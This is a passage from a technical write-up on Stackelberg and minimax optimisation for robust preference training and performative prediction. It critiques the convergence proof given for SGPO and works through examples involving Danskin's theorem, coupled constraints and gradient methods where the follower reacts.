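The appendix uses a different objective, with the new policy's own gaps inside log σ. This objective depends on the policy again, but the adversary no longer affects it. The expectation is still over ξ drawn from P_t, but the quantity inside it no longer depends on ξ, so P_t drops out. The leader is then taking proximal steps on what is effectively the DPO objective.

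The same thing happens in the practical algorithm, which weights the training examples using the solution of the worst-case program. The program's constraints make the weights for each pair sum to one, so each pair counts exactly as much as it would in DPO. The program therefore can't account for any gain over DPO.

In the game with unlimited gaps, this mistake happens to be harmless to the leader. The worst case equals the DPO objective minus ε, so a policy that approaches the DPO optimum also approaches the best commitment, though it would do so even without an adversary. When the gaps are limited, the worst case and the DPO objective can rank policies differently, and the leader may approach a policy that isn't the best commitment.

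One could instead recentre the ball on the new policy inside the leader's step. This would make the step correct, but the leader would then solve the whole robust problem, plus a penalty, in every round, and the separate follower update would have no purpose. The repaired payoff depends on both players' moves, so alternating between their updates still serves a purpose.

### Similar values can come from very different replies

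Chu and colleagues argue that when two leader policies are close, the follower's optimal payoffs are close, and infer that its replies are close too. This inference is invalid. For example, suppose the follower minimises sy over y between −1 and 1, where the leader's policy determines s.

| s | Follower's reply | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1 | −0.001 |
| −0.001 | 1 | −0.001 |

The optimal values are equal, but the replies are at opposite ends of the interval. A smaller change in s doesn't bring the replies closer together, because the reply jumps whenever s changes sign.

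Curvature in the follower's objective prevents the jump, as the transport penalty did in the one-feature classifier. Even then, comparing payoff values gives too weak a bound for a contraction. With curvature η, a reply whose payoff is within δ of the optimum is guaranteed only to lie within √(2δ/η) of the best reply, which is far larger than δ when δ is small. Comparing slopes, as in the proof for alternating best responses, gives the proportional bound required.

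The conclusion holds for SGPO with limited gaps, although Chu and colleagues' argument doesn't establish it. The adversary's best reply moves probability from the lowest gaps down to −B until it runs out of budget. With gaps of 0 and 4, ε = 0.1 and B = 5, it moves 2% of the probability from 0 to −5. If the policy raises the lower gap to 1, the adversary moves 1.67% instead. The Wasserstein distance between these two replies is 0.5, the same as the average change in the gaps. A short calculation shows that the distance between replies never exceeds the average change in the gaps.

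Repairing the payoff makes the follower's best response jump again. The follower must now specify which pairs it attacks, and its payoff is linear in the attack weights wᵢ. If it can attack only one of two pairs, it attacks the weaker one, and it switches completely when the policy makes the other pair slightly weaker. This is the sy example again, with s determined by the difference between the two gaps. A developer can smooth the switch by subtracting (η/2)wᵢ² from the follower's payoff for each pair, but the follower then spreads its attack more widely.

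### The penalty's centre moves too

The next step bounds how far apart two new policies can be. Let x be the leader's policy parameters, y the follower's reply, and f(x, y) the leader's loss. With y fixed, the slope of f in x rises by at least m per unit of x, where m is the leader's own curvature. When the leader's starting policy moves by one unit, the resulting change in the follower's reply changes the slope of f in x by at most K, where K is the coupling.

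Now take two starting policies a distance d apart. The follower's replies to them can make the slopes differ by Kd. The proximal penalties also have different centres, because each pulls the leader back towards its own starting policy, and this contributes another λd. The penalised loss has curvature of at least λ + m, so

distance between the new policies ≤ [(λ + K)/(λ + m)] · d.

Chu and colleagues leave out the contribution from the centres. Without it, the factor would be K/(λ + m), and a large enough λ would make the updates contract in any game. This is wrong even for a leader with no adversary. If f = x²/2, then m = 1 and K = 0, so the incomplete factor is zero and the leader would reach the optimum in one round. With λ = 9, the leader actually moves from x to 0.9x, which matches the full factor.

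| λ | K = 0.5, centre omitted | K = 0.5, centre included | K = 2, centre omitted | K = 2, centre included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.02 | 1.01 |

All rows use m = 1. With the centre included, the factor is below one only if K is less than m, whatever λ is. A larger penalty moves the factor closer to one, from above or below.

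This agrees with a known result on retraining. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (2020) proves that full best responses and proximal steps both converge under the same condition, K < m. We can't expect a much stronger result if the follower may react in any way. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) constructs a problem that has no equilibrium when K ≥ m. Where stable points do exist, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard even when K/m exceeds one by only a small amount proportional to the required accuracy. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

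Randomising over several models avoids this barrier. A learner has no regret if its average loss on the data it saw approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that picking at random among all the models such a learner has produced is approximately stable, however the population reacts. In the earlier example where the outcome jumps at one half and retraining alternates forever, retraining on all the data so far brings the model close to one half. For strongly convex losses, the remaining instability after T rounds is of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers the mixture of models, not the last one, so a developer who wants to release a single policy can't rely on it.

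### The equilibrium has to be a fixed point

In the last step of the proof, Chu and colleagues identify the limit with the Stackelberg equilibrium. They assume that the Stackelberg policy is a best response to its own worst-case distribution when that distribution is held fixed. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, and a Stackelberg equilibrium need not satisfy it.

In SGPO as printed, the assumption holds trivially, because every policy is a best response to a fixed distribution. With the appendix's objective, it can be false. Suppose the leader must choose between the two policies compared earlier, one with gaps of 0 and 4 and one with two gaps of 0.85. With gaps limited to ±5, the second has the better worst case, so it is the Stackelberg policy. The appendix's objective leaves out the adversary and slightly favors the first, so without a proximal penalty, a leader that starts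 at the Stackelberg policy would switch to the first.

### A theorem that does follow

The plan of the proof works under four conditions:

- The payoff depends on both players' moves, and the follower has the same options against every policy, as in the repaired game.
- Every policy has exactly one best reply, which changes by at most K_F per unit of change in the policy.
- The leader's loss has curvature of at least m in its own move, its slope changes by at most β per unit of change in the reply, and K = βK_F is less than m.
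- The Stackelberg equilibrium (x*, y*) is also a Nash equilibrium.

Then the alternating updates satisfy

‖x_{t+1} − x*‖ ≤ [(λ + K)/(λ + m)] · ‖x_t − x*‖.

By the Nash condition, x* minimises the leader's loss against y*, and it remains the minimiser when a penalty centred on x* is added. The leader's step therefore maps x* to itself, and applying the distance bound to x_t and x* shows that x_t converges to x*. The follower's replies also converge, because they stay within K_F‖x_t − x*‖ of y*. If the conditions hold only near the equilibrium, the result is local and also requires that the leader's step doesn't jump to a better policy far away.

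In a zero-sum game, the last condition follows from the others. When the best reply is unique, the slope of V at any policy equals the slope of f with the reply held fixed, so at a policy that minimises V, f(·, y*) has no downhill direction. Since f is convex in x, that policy also minimises f(·, y*). In a general-sum game, the Nash condition is an additional restriction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs retraining problems whose only stable point gives the leader its highest possible loss.

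The rate this theorem guarantees is best at λ = 0, so the theorem gives no reason to use a proximal penalty. Yet in the quadratic game with a = c = 1 and b = 2, where the updates diverged, adding a penalty made them converge.

### Damping works when the follower pushes back

In that game m = 1 and K = b²/c = 4. At λ = 4 the contraction bound is (λ + K)/(λ + m) = 8/5, which would allow the error to grow, but the true factor is (λ − K)/(λ + m) = 0. The bound has the wrong sign for K because it uses only the size of the follower's effect on the leader's slope and covers the worst case for its direction.

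In a zero-sum quadratic game, the follower's reply pushes the leader back towards the equilibrium, because raising x by one unit leads to a reply that raises the leader's slope by b²/c, which is never negative. The penalty therefore only has to stop the leader from overshooting. The contraction bound also has to cover general-sum games, such as the retraining example with outcome 1 + 2θ, where the reply pushes the leader away from the equilibrium.

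The proximal method studied in *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (2020) penalizes both players and uses the same effect. Under a condition called interaction dominance, the interaction between the players is strong enough to outweigh unfavorable curvature in each player's own move. The smoothed game then curves upward for one player and downward for the other, even if the original does not.

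For the repaired preference game, an argument about V replaces the contraction. At x_t, V and f(·, y_t) have the same value and the same slope. As the leader moves away, the slopes separate by at most K per unit, so after a move of length d

V(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_{t+1}, y_t) + (K/2)d².

The leader could have stayed at x_t, so its penalised loss can't be higher after the step:

f(x_{t+1}, y_t) + (λ/2)d² ≤ f(x_t, y_t) = V(x_t).

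Combining the two gives

V(x_{t+1}) ≤ V(x_t) − ((λ − K)/2)d².

If λ exceeds K, the leader's worst-case loss falls in every round the leader moves. If m is also positive and the leader fully solves its penalised problem, the excess of V over its minimum shrinks to at most λ/(λ + m) of its previous size each round. In the diverging quadratic game, λ = 4 guarantees a factor of 0.8, or a 1,000-fold reduction in 31 rounds. So Chu and colleagues' updates, applied to the repaired payoff with a smoothed follower, converge linearly when the penalty is large enough, whether or not K is less than m.

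In the preference game, damping allows convergence to be guaranteed with a much smaller follower penalty η. Suppose the policy can set each pair's gap gᵢ separately, with a penalty of 0.05gᵢ², and the follower can lower a gap by c = 4, with a penalty of (η/2)wᵢ². Omitting the shared factor 1/n, the leader's curvature m is at least 0.1. A unit change in the attack on a pair changes the leader's slope by at most 0.762, and a unit change in the pair's gap changes the attack by at most 0.762/η. The coupling is therefore at most 0.762²/η, or 0.58/η, so the contraction theorem needs η above 5.8. With damping, η can be 1, and λ = 0.58 then guarantees contraction by a factor of 0.85 per round, or a 1,000-fold reduction in 44 rounds.

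### How much carries over to a neural network

The curvature condition is the hardest to meet. In a tiny network whose gap is the product uv of two weights, trained towards a gap of 2, the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both optimal, but their midpoint (1.5, 1.5) gives 2.25. A convex loss can't have a worse point between two optima, so this loss isn't convex in the weights. Along the curve uv = 2 the loss is flat, so m is at most zero, and K can't be smaller than m unless the follower doesn't react at all. Large networks have many such flat directions. A penalty on the weights adds curvature, but it has to outweigh any downward curvature in the loss, and it changes the optimum.

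Khorsandi and colleagues avoid these flat directions by placing a condition on predictions, but networks generally fail the condition's other convexity requirement. Formenti and colleagues claim linear convergence for their algorithm only in the tabular setting, where each probability can be adjusted separately, and describe the neural version as an analogue. A similar limit on SGPO's theorem would have been appropriate.

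Using fresh data in each round also makes convergence harder to guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues' result for retraining on samples requires the coupling to be below half the curvature, and it guarantees only that the model reaches a neighbourhood of the stable point.

The inequality for V holds under weaker assumptions. It doesn't require convexity or an exact solution to the leader's problem. If λ is above K, any step that improves the penalised loss against the follower's current best reply also lowers the worst-case loss. This is a realistic aim for a network with a smooth loss and a follower whose best reply is unique and changes gradually. But nobody is likely to know K for a language model, and it may be so large in some directions that a λ above it makes training very slow. A follower that is itself a neural network will usually find only an approximate reply, which may change abruptly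 even if the exact one wouldn't. V can also fall steadily and then level off at a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better policy exists.

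## Whether the resting point is the leader's best commitment

Alternating best responses can rest only at a pair of moves that answer each other. A Stackelberg leader wants the minimum of V, which also counts how the follower would react if the leader moved. If the follower's best response y*(x) changes smoothly, the chain rule separates these two considerations:

V′(x) = f_x(x, y*(x)) + f_y(x, y*(x)) · y*′(x).

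Here f_x and f_y are the slopes of the leader's loss in x and in y. The first term is the direct slope, with the follower's move held fixed. The second is the reaction term, which alternating play leaves out. In a zero-sum game where the follower always has the same options, the reaction term is zero. It generally isn't zero if the leader's move changes the follower's options, or if the follower's aim is not the exact opposite of the leader's.

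### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem (1966) gives the slope of V as the direct slope at the follower's reply, V′(x) = f_x(x, y*(x)). This holds if the follower's set is compact and doesn't depend on x, f and f_x are continuous, and the follower has only one best response to x.

The proof compares x with a nearby point x + h, for a small positive h. The follower can still play its old reply y*(x) after the leader moves, so V(x + h) is at least f(x + h, y*(x)). It could also have played its new reply before the move, so V(x) is at least f(x, y*(x + h)). Together these give

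f(x + h, y*(x)) − f(x, y*(x)) ≤ V(x + h) − V(x) ≤ f(x + h, y*(x + h)) − f(x, y*(x + h)).

When we divide by h and let h shrink to zero, both outer terms become f_x(x, y*(x)), because the new reply approaches the old one. Both comparisons require the follower to have the same options at x and x + h. The argument also relies on the reply being unique. In the earlier game with payoff xy, V(x) = |x| has a corner at zero, where the follower is indifferent and the direct slope could be anything from −1 to 1, depending on the reply.

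As explained earlier, this equality makes a Stackelberg equilibrium also a Nash equilibrium when f is convex in x, so alternating play can rest there. Without convexity, equal slopes aren't enough. In the quadratic game with a = −1 and b = c = 2, the direct slope at the follower's reply is −x + 2x = x, which equals V′(x), yet a leader that fully best-responds moves away from the equilibrium at zero.

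However, V can be convex even when f is not convex in x. Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, give the example f(x, y) = x³y − ½x²y², with both moves between −1 and 1. The follower's best response is y = x, so V(x) = ½x⁴, which is convex, although f is not convex in x when y = −1. A leader that descends V can therefore reach its best commitment in some games where f is not convex in x.

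### A limit that both players share

A small game from Goktas and Greenwald (2022), in *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, shows what a coupled constraint changes. The leader minimises and the follower maximises

f(x, y) = x² + y + 1,

with both moves between −1 and 1 and with x + y at most 1. The payoff is convex in x and concave in y, and the constraint is linear.

The follower wants y as large as possible, so it plays 1 when x is negative and 1 − x otherwise. With y fixed, the leader minimizes x², and it can always choose x = 0 because y never exceeds 1. Alternating play therefore reaches (0, 1) within one round from any start and stays there, with a loss of 2. Committing to x = ½ would lower the follower's reply to ½ and the loss to ¼ + ½ + 1 = 1.75. Even if alternating play starts at (½, ½), the leader moves to 0, the follower moves to 1, and the loss rises to 2.

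| Leader's move | Follower's reply | V | Direct slope | Slope of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.8125 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At x = 0.25 the two slopes have opposite signs. Raising x increases x², but it also leaves the follower less room, and the second effect is larger.

The leader does better by going first here. If the follower went first, it would choose y = 1, the leader would answer with x = 0, and the loss would be 2 instead of 1.75. When the follower's set is fixed, a player never does worse by moving last than by moving first. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (2025) notes that linear coupled constraints can break this rule, and lists adversarial training as an application of such problems.

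The 2021 paper uses the same payoff with the limit x + y ≤ 0, and alternating play then has many resting points. If the leader starts at −0.5, the follower plays 0.5. The leader would like to move closer to zero, but the limit doesn't allow it, so both players stay where they are. The same happens from every negative start. The loss at these points can be as high as 3 (at x = −1), while the best commitment, x = 0.5, gives 0.75.

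### The missing multiplier

To find the correct slope, write the constraint as g(x, y) ≥ 0, so that g = 1 − x − y in the example with the limit of 1. When the constraint binds, the follower's optimum satisfies

f_y + λg_y = 0,

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier, the rate at which the follower would gain if the limit were looser. The follower also stays on the boundary as x changes, so g_x + g_y · y*′(x) = 0. Substituting both equations into the reaction term gives

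f_y · y*′ = −λg_y · y*′ = λg_x,

and therefore V′(x) = f_x + λg_x. In the example, one more unit of room would raise the follower's payoff by 1, so λ = 1. Since g_x = −1, the slope of V is 2x − 1, which is zero at x = ½. For negative x the shared limit doesn't bind, λ is zero, and Danskin's formula applies.

Redescribing the follower's move can remove the need for the multiplier. Suppose the leader chooses x between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses how much of the shared limit to leave unused. If it leaves s unused, then y = 1 − x − s and the payoff is

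x² − x + 2 − s.

The follower can choose any amount of unused room, s, between 0 and 1 whatever the leader does, and its best choice is s = 0. The leader's best response is now x = ½, so alternating play reaches the best commitment in one round. The outcomes available near the equilibrium haven't changed, but holding the follower's move fixed now means holding s fixed, so y adjusts as x changes.

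### Algorithms that use the multiplier

In Goktas and Greenwald's 2021 algorithms, the leader takes gradient steps with the corrected slope, f_x + λg_x. One algorithm assumes that an outside procedure supplies a nearly best reply in every round, while the other computes the reply with an inner loop of gradient ascent. Both also need the multipliers, which most constrained solvers return along with the reply. The table gives the order of the number of steps needed to bring both players within ε of their optimal payoffs.

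| How the algorithm gets the follower's reply | V convex | V strongly convex |
|---|---|---|
| Outside procedure | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Inner gradient ascent | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| Inner gradient ascent, f strongly concave in y | (1/ε²) log(1/ε) | (1/ε) log(1/ε) |

The guarantees require that V be convex and that every commitment leave the follower some move strictly inside its limits. The game with x + y ≤ 1 fails the first requirement. Its V has a slope of 2x to the left of zero and 2x − 1 to the right, so the slope drops from 0 to −1 at zero, whereas the slope of a convex function never decreases. As a result, a leader that starts at x = −0.5 with a step size of 0.1 moves to −0.4, then −0.32, and approaches zero without crossing it. Its loss approaches 2, although V continues to fall to the right of zero.

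In 2022 Goktas and Greenwald looked for methods to update both players at once, without an inner loop. They first treated the multiplier as another variable for the leader's side to minimise over, but on the same game this method can rest at (0, 1) with λ = 0, whatever the step sizes. They then assumed that the leader knows the equilibrium multiplier λ* in advance. For any x, the maximum over y of f + λ*g is at least V(x), and the two are equal at the best commitment. The leader can therefore minimise this maximum, which has no coupled constraint and is convex when f and g are convex in x.

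Knowing λ* still isn't enough for the follower. In the example, λ* = 1 and f + λ*g = x² − x + 2, which doesn't contain y, so a follower that climbs this function never moves. One of their methods avoids the problem by requiring f to be strictly concave in y, and averages the moves over the run. Another lets the follower climb f itself within its current limits, and returns the moves from a randomly chosen round. Both bring the payoff within ε of its equilibrium value in on the order of 1/ε² steps, though the second does so only on average.

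A developer should let the follower best-respond to the leader's final commitment before judging it, because a payoff close to the equilibrium value doesn't prove that the commitment is good. In the example, the pair (0, 0.75) has a payoff of exactly 1.75, but only because the follower hasn't finished responding. The leader's worst case at x = 0 is 2.

Assuming that λ* is known also avoids much of the difficulty. Goktas and Greenwald derive λ* in closed form for a class of games that includes a standard model of markets in which buyers have fixed budgets. *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the best commitment under coupled constraints is NP-hard in general, even with linear constraints and a payoff that is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. No known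 efficient algorithm solves every instance of such a problem.

The difficulty comes from multiple local minima, which a second linear constraint on the follower can create. If the follower must satisfy both y ≤ 1 − x and y ≤ 1 + x, it plays 1 − |x|, and V(x) = x² − |x| + 2 has local minima at −½ and ½. With n copies of this game, V has 2ⁿ local minima, and adding a term that links the copies can make it hard to tell which is lowest.

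Constraints are much easier to handle when each player's limits don't depend on the other's choice. The method in *First-Order Methods for Solving Convex (Strongly) Concave Minimax Problems with Functional Constraints* (Xu and Ying, 2026) needs on the order of 1/ε gradient evaluations when the payoff is convex in x and strongly concave in y. *A single loop method for quadratic minmax optimization* (2026) gives a method with guaranteed polynomial running time when the follower's set doesn't depend on the leader. For coupled constraints, that method searches for a class of stationary points.

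Cao and colleagues replace the coupled constraint with a penalty. In the worked example, this would let the follower exceed the shared limit by v for a penalty of (k/2)v². With k = 10 and the leader at x = ½, the follower plays 0.6 and exceeds the limit by 0.1. The penalty then contributes −10 × 0.1 = −1 to the leader's slope, which is the missing multiplier term. A second small penalty, on the size of y, makes the best response unique. The follower's set is now fixed, so Danskin's theorem applies. The algorithm gradually strengthens the first penalty and weakens the second.

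On the paper's own test problem, with two variables per player, three earlier methods sometimes stopped at a point that wasn't even a local minimum of V, while the penalty method reached the best commitment from every starting point on a grid. But the penalty method doesn't remove every false resting point. In the worked example, the penalised slope is still zero at x = 0, so small exact gradient steps from the left can stall there. Gradient noise would help by carrying x slightly above 0, where the slope pushes it towards ½.

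### The moving ball in SGPO

SGPO is an extreme case of a coupled constraint. In Chu and colleagues' formulation, the policy affects the payoff only by setting the centre of the ball that the follower must choose from. The direct slope is therefore always zero, and the whole slope of V comes from the movement of the ball.

For the earlier policy with gaps of 0 and 4, with ε = 0.1 and gaps limited to ±5, raising the lower gap improves the worst case by about 0.257 per unit and the DPO objective by 0.25 per unit. The small difference comes from the adversary. A leader that holds the distribution fixed accounts for neither effect. The repaired game, with its fixed set of shifts, corrects this in the same way as the unused room in the small example.

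### A follower with its own aim

The reaction term can also survive when the follower's options are fixed. Let the leader minimise F(x, y) while the follower maximises a different function G(x, y). The slope of the leader's value function is

V′(x) = F_x + F_y · y*′(x).

When the follower's best response lies in the interior of its set, G_y is zero there. If G = F, then F_y is zero too and the reaction term disappears. Otherwise F_y is usually nonzero, and alternating play omits a reaction term that matters to the leader.

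An adversary's objective can differ from the exact opposite of the leader's merely because it includes a penalty that the leader's does not. In the earlier one-feature classifier with a transport penalty of c = 200, alternating play settles on a weight of 0.67. This is the leader's best commitment if its objective also subtracts the penalty from the loss. If the leader's objective is the loss alone, its best commitment is a weight of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.9975 instead of 0.9978. The difference is small here, but it arises whenever a developer trains with a penalised adversary and judges the result without the penalty.

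Perdomo and colleagues draw this distinction for models that change their own data. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it already causes, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself cause. When people adapt their features to a classifier, the optimal model is the leader's commitment in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

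"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + (μ + ρθ)X, so for positive ρ the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ρ), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ρ). With μ = ρ = 0.2 and X = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, which is also the true probability. The optimal model predicts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77. This exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which gives the optimal model a slightly lower squared loss, 0.183 against 0.188. A developer who needs accurate probabilities may still prefer the stable model.

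### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model θ_S and every optimal model θ_O satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lρ/γ.

L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. As before, ρ is the sensitivity of the data and γ is the curvature of the loss.

To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. On the data that θ_S causes, θ_S has the lowest loss, so curvature makes the loss of θ_O higher by at least (γ/2)d². Moving from that data to the data θ_O causes can lower the loss of θ_O by at most Lρd. But the loss of θ_O on the data it causes is no higher than the loss of θ_S on the data θ_S causes, so (γ/2)d² can't exceed Lρd, which gives the bound.

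The bound is useful when the data barely changes in response to the model. With L = γ = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the stable model is within 0.1 of an optimal one. For larger values of Lρ/γ, the bound may exceed the size of the whole parameter range, which makes it uninformative.

Even when V is convex, retraining can settle at a point that isn't the leader's best commitment. *Outside the Echo Chamber*, by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, gives an example in which the outcome has mean μ and standard deviation ρ|θ|, where θ is the prediction. With a loss of half the squared error, V is convex for every ρ, and retraining reaches the stable point θ = μ in one round. The optimal prediction is μ/(1 + ρ²). At ρ = 1, the prediction and expected loss from retraining are both twice their optimal values.

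### Converging to the worst point

Another of their examples is more troubling. It uses a loss from the earlier discussion of retraining, with data z = ρθ:

−βθz + (γ/2)θ².

After z has responded, the leader's loss is V(θ) = (γ/2 − ρβ)θ². As before, retraining multiplies θ by ρβ/γ each round and converges to zero when ρ < γ/β. But V curves downward when ρ > γ/(2β), which makes zero the leader's worst model. For every sensitivity in the interval

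γ/(2β) < ρ < γ/β,

retraining therefore converges to the point that maximises the leader's loss. The shortfall grows with the square of the largest permitted θ, so it can be as large as one likes.

With β = γ = 1 and ρ = 0.75, a leader that starts at θ = 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42. Its loss rises toward zero, from −0.25 to −0.14, −0.08 and −0.04. The parameter changes shrink each round, so a developer who watched only those changes would conclude that training was going well.

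Retraining fails because it follows the direct slope, (γ − ρβ)θ, rather than the slope of V, (γ − 2ρβ)θ. Inside the interval, following the direct slope moves θ towards zero, while following the slope of V moves it away.

The next table restricts θ to the range from −1 to 1 and starts retraining from 0.1.

| Sensitivity ρ | Where retraining ends | V(θ) | Quality of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25θ² | Best |
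| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | All models are equal |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.25θ² | Worst |
| 1.25 | 1 | −0.75θ² | Best |

In the last row, the sensitivity is too high for the convergence theorem to apply, but retraining drifts to the edge of the range, which happens to be optimal. In this example, the leader can end up worse off when the theorem's condition holds than when it fails.

This can't happen when the follower maximises the leader's loss over a fixed set, because any resting point of alternating play is then a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this example the follower partly helps the leader. It maximises θz − z²/(2ρ), so its best response is z = ρθ. The example is therefore a warning more for games with users, customers, cooperating models or adversaries with their own aims than for standard worst-case training.

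### Aiming for the optimum directly

To find the optimum, the leader has to learn how the follower's reply changes as its own model changes. The simplest methods deploy slightly different models, measure the loss each one causes, and estimate the slope of V from the differences. If V is convex and the model has d parameters, these methods need on the order of d²/Δ² samples to come within Δ of the lowest loss, according to *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

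Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic reduce this by modelling the follower. They assume that the data shifts linearly with the model, deploy random models to estimate the shift, and minimise the loss that the estimate predicts. In the example above, deploying θ = 1 and observing z = 0.75 is enough to infer that z = 0.75θ, so the best models are at the ends of the range. If the loss is suitably smooth and convex and the data has about as many dimensions as the model, the method needs on the order of d/Δ samples.

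In their credit-scoring simulation at low sensitivity, this two-stage method needed only a few thousand samples, while the method that used only measured losses hadn't fully converged after a million. Both produced more accurate classifiers than retraining did. At a very high sensitivity, where no guarantee applied, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. But the simulation shifts the data linearly, as the method assumes, so it doesn't test what happens when that assumption is wrong.

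Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a related method by Izzo and colleagues, which fits a differentiable model of the data's probability density. The method adds a term to the direct slope, equal to the average of the loss times the slope of the log density in θ. If we add random noise of variance 1 to z in the example above, this term equals −ρβθ, which is the term that retraining leaves out.

V need not be convex if the leader can explore enough. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), the leader also uses the data from one deployment to evaluate other models. A candidate's loss on that data differs from its true V by at most Lρ times its distance from the deployed model. Suppose Lρ = 0.5, and a candidate at distance 0.2 has a loss of 0.6 on the existing data. Its true V is at least 0.5, so a leader that already knows a model with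 V = 0.4 can reject the candidate without deploying it.

Their algorithm approaches the set of optimal models, and after T deployments its excess loss is of order T^(−1/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d measures how many dimensions the nearly optimal models spread over, which can be smaller than the number of parameters. Even at d = 10, halving the excess loss takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. This rules out training all the weights of a large network this way, but the method could be practical for tuning a few settings, such as a threshold or a penalty weight.

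*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies reinforcement learning in which a deployed policy can change both the rewards and how its environment behaves. It notes that earlier work used retraining to find stable policies, and it aims to find the optimal one instead.

In robust training the follower is usually a program, so the leader can test a new commitment computationally instead of deploying it. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that simple retraining works well when simulating the response takes little computation. But a simulator only makes each round easier to run, and in the example with z = 0.75θ, simulated retraining would still reach the worst model. The simulator is more useful for estimating V itself, by running the follower to its best response against each candidate commitment and comparing the leader's resulting losses.

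## Small gradient steps with a faster follower

Computing the follower's best response to every candidate commitment gives a reliable estimate of V, but it takes a lot of computation when the follower is a large model. Gradient methods need less because they move the leader in small steps. They differ in how much the follower improves between leader steps and in whether the leader's gradient accounts for the follower's reaction.

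### Gradient descent on the value function

In one method, the follower still solves its problem almost fully each round, but the leader then takes a single small gradient step instead of a best response. By Danskin's theorem, this step descends V if the game is zero-sum and the follower set is fixed.

In the second quadratic game, f(x, y) = −(1/2)x² + 2xy − y², the follower's best response is y = x and the slope of V is x. A gradient step of size α therefore moves the leader from x to (1 − α)x, so the leader approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium at zero for any α below 2. Alternating full best responses can't stay at that equilibrium.

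Errors by the follower limit how close the leader gets to zero. If the follower stops at x + e instead of x, its payoff is e² below its best and the leader's slope is wrong by 2e. So even if the follower always comes within 0.01 of its best payoff, the leader can stop as far as 0.2 from zero.

Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth payoffs. Since V can have corners, they measure progress on a smoothed copy of it, whose value at x is the minimum over x′ of V(x′) + ℓ‖x′ − x‖², where ℓ limits how fast the gradient of f changes. After T steps, the squared slope of the smoothed function, averaged over the run, is at most a term of order 1/√T plus 4ℓ times the follower's payoff error. More leader steps shrink only the first term. The method guarantees only a nearly flat point of V, which may not be its lowest.

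### Adding the follower's reaction to the leader's gradient

In a general-sum game, where the leader minimises F and the follower maximises G, the slope of V also contains the reaction term F_y · y*′(x). Fiez and colleagues include this term in the leader's gradient. At an interior best response G_y = 0, and this stays true as x changes, so G_yx + G_yy · y*′(x) = 0. Solving for y*′ gives the leader's slope:

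F_x − F_y · G_yx / G_yy.

With many variables, multiplication by the inverse of the follower's matrix of second derivatives replaces the division.

The extra term vanishes if the follower's move doesn't affect the leader's loss, or if the follower's best response doesn't depend on x. In a zero-sum game it also vanishes once the follower has best-responded, but until then it corrects for a follower that lags behind. In the second quadratic game, the formula gives

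(−x + 2y) + (2x − 2y) = x,

which is the slope of V wherever the follower happens to be. The correction is exact here because the payoff is quadratic, and approximate otherwise.

The term matters more in the earlier example where retraining converged to the worst model, with loss −θz + ½θ² and data z = 0.75θ. It changes the leader's slope from 0.25θ to −0.5θ, so the leader moves away from the worst model instead of towards it.

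The leader needs the follower's objective and its second derivatives to use the formula, and these derivatives take a lot of computation for a large network. Fiez and colleagues compare the formula with LOLA, an older rule that takes less computation and includes only the follower's next gradient step instead of its whole reaction. If the follower's step size in the same example is 0.1, the leader's slope under LOLA is 0.25θ − 0.1θ = 0.15θ, and the model still moves toward the worst point.

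For zero-sum games, Fiez and colleagues prove that the only stable resting points of their method are local Stackelberg equilibria. With noisy gradients, the updates converge to such an equilibrium with probability one if the leader's step size shrinks faster than the follower's, the moves stay bounded, and some further stability conditions hold. Their guarantee for general-sum games is weaker, because the updates may cycle or settle at a stable point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium.

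### Moving both players at once

The cheapest method drops both the inner loop and the reaction term. Each player takes one gradient step at the same time, and the follower's step size is τ times the leader's:

x ← x − α f_x and y ← y + τα f_y.

This is a two-timescale update. Jin and colleagues note that when the steps are small, a ratio of τ = 10 has roughly the same effect as taking ten follower steps for each leader step.

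In the second quadratic game, f_x = −x + 2y and f_y = 2x − 2y. For very small steps, the two moves therefore change at the rates

x′ = x − 2y and y′ = 2τx − 2τy.

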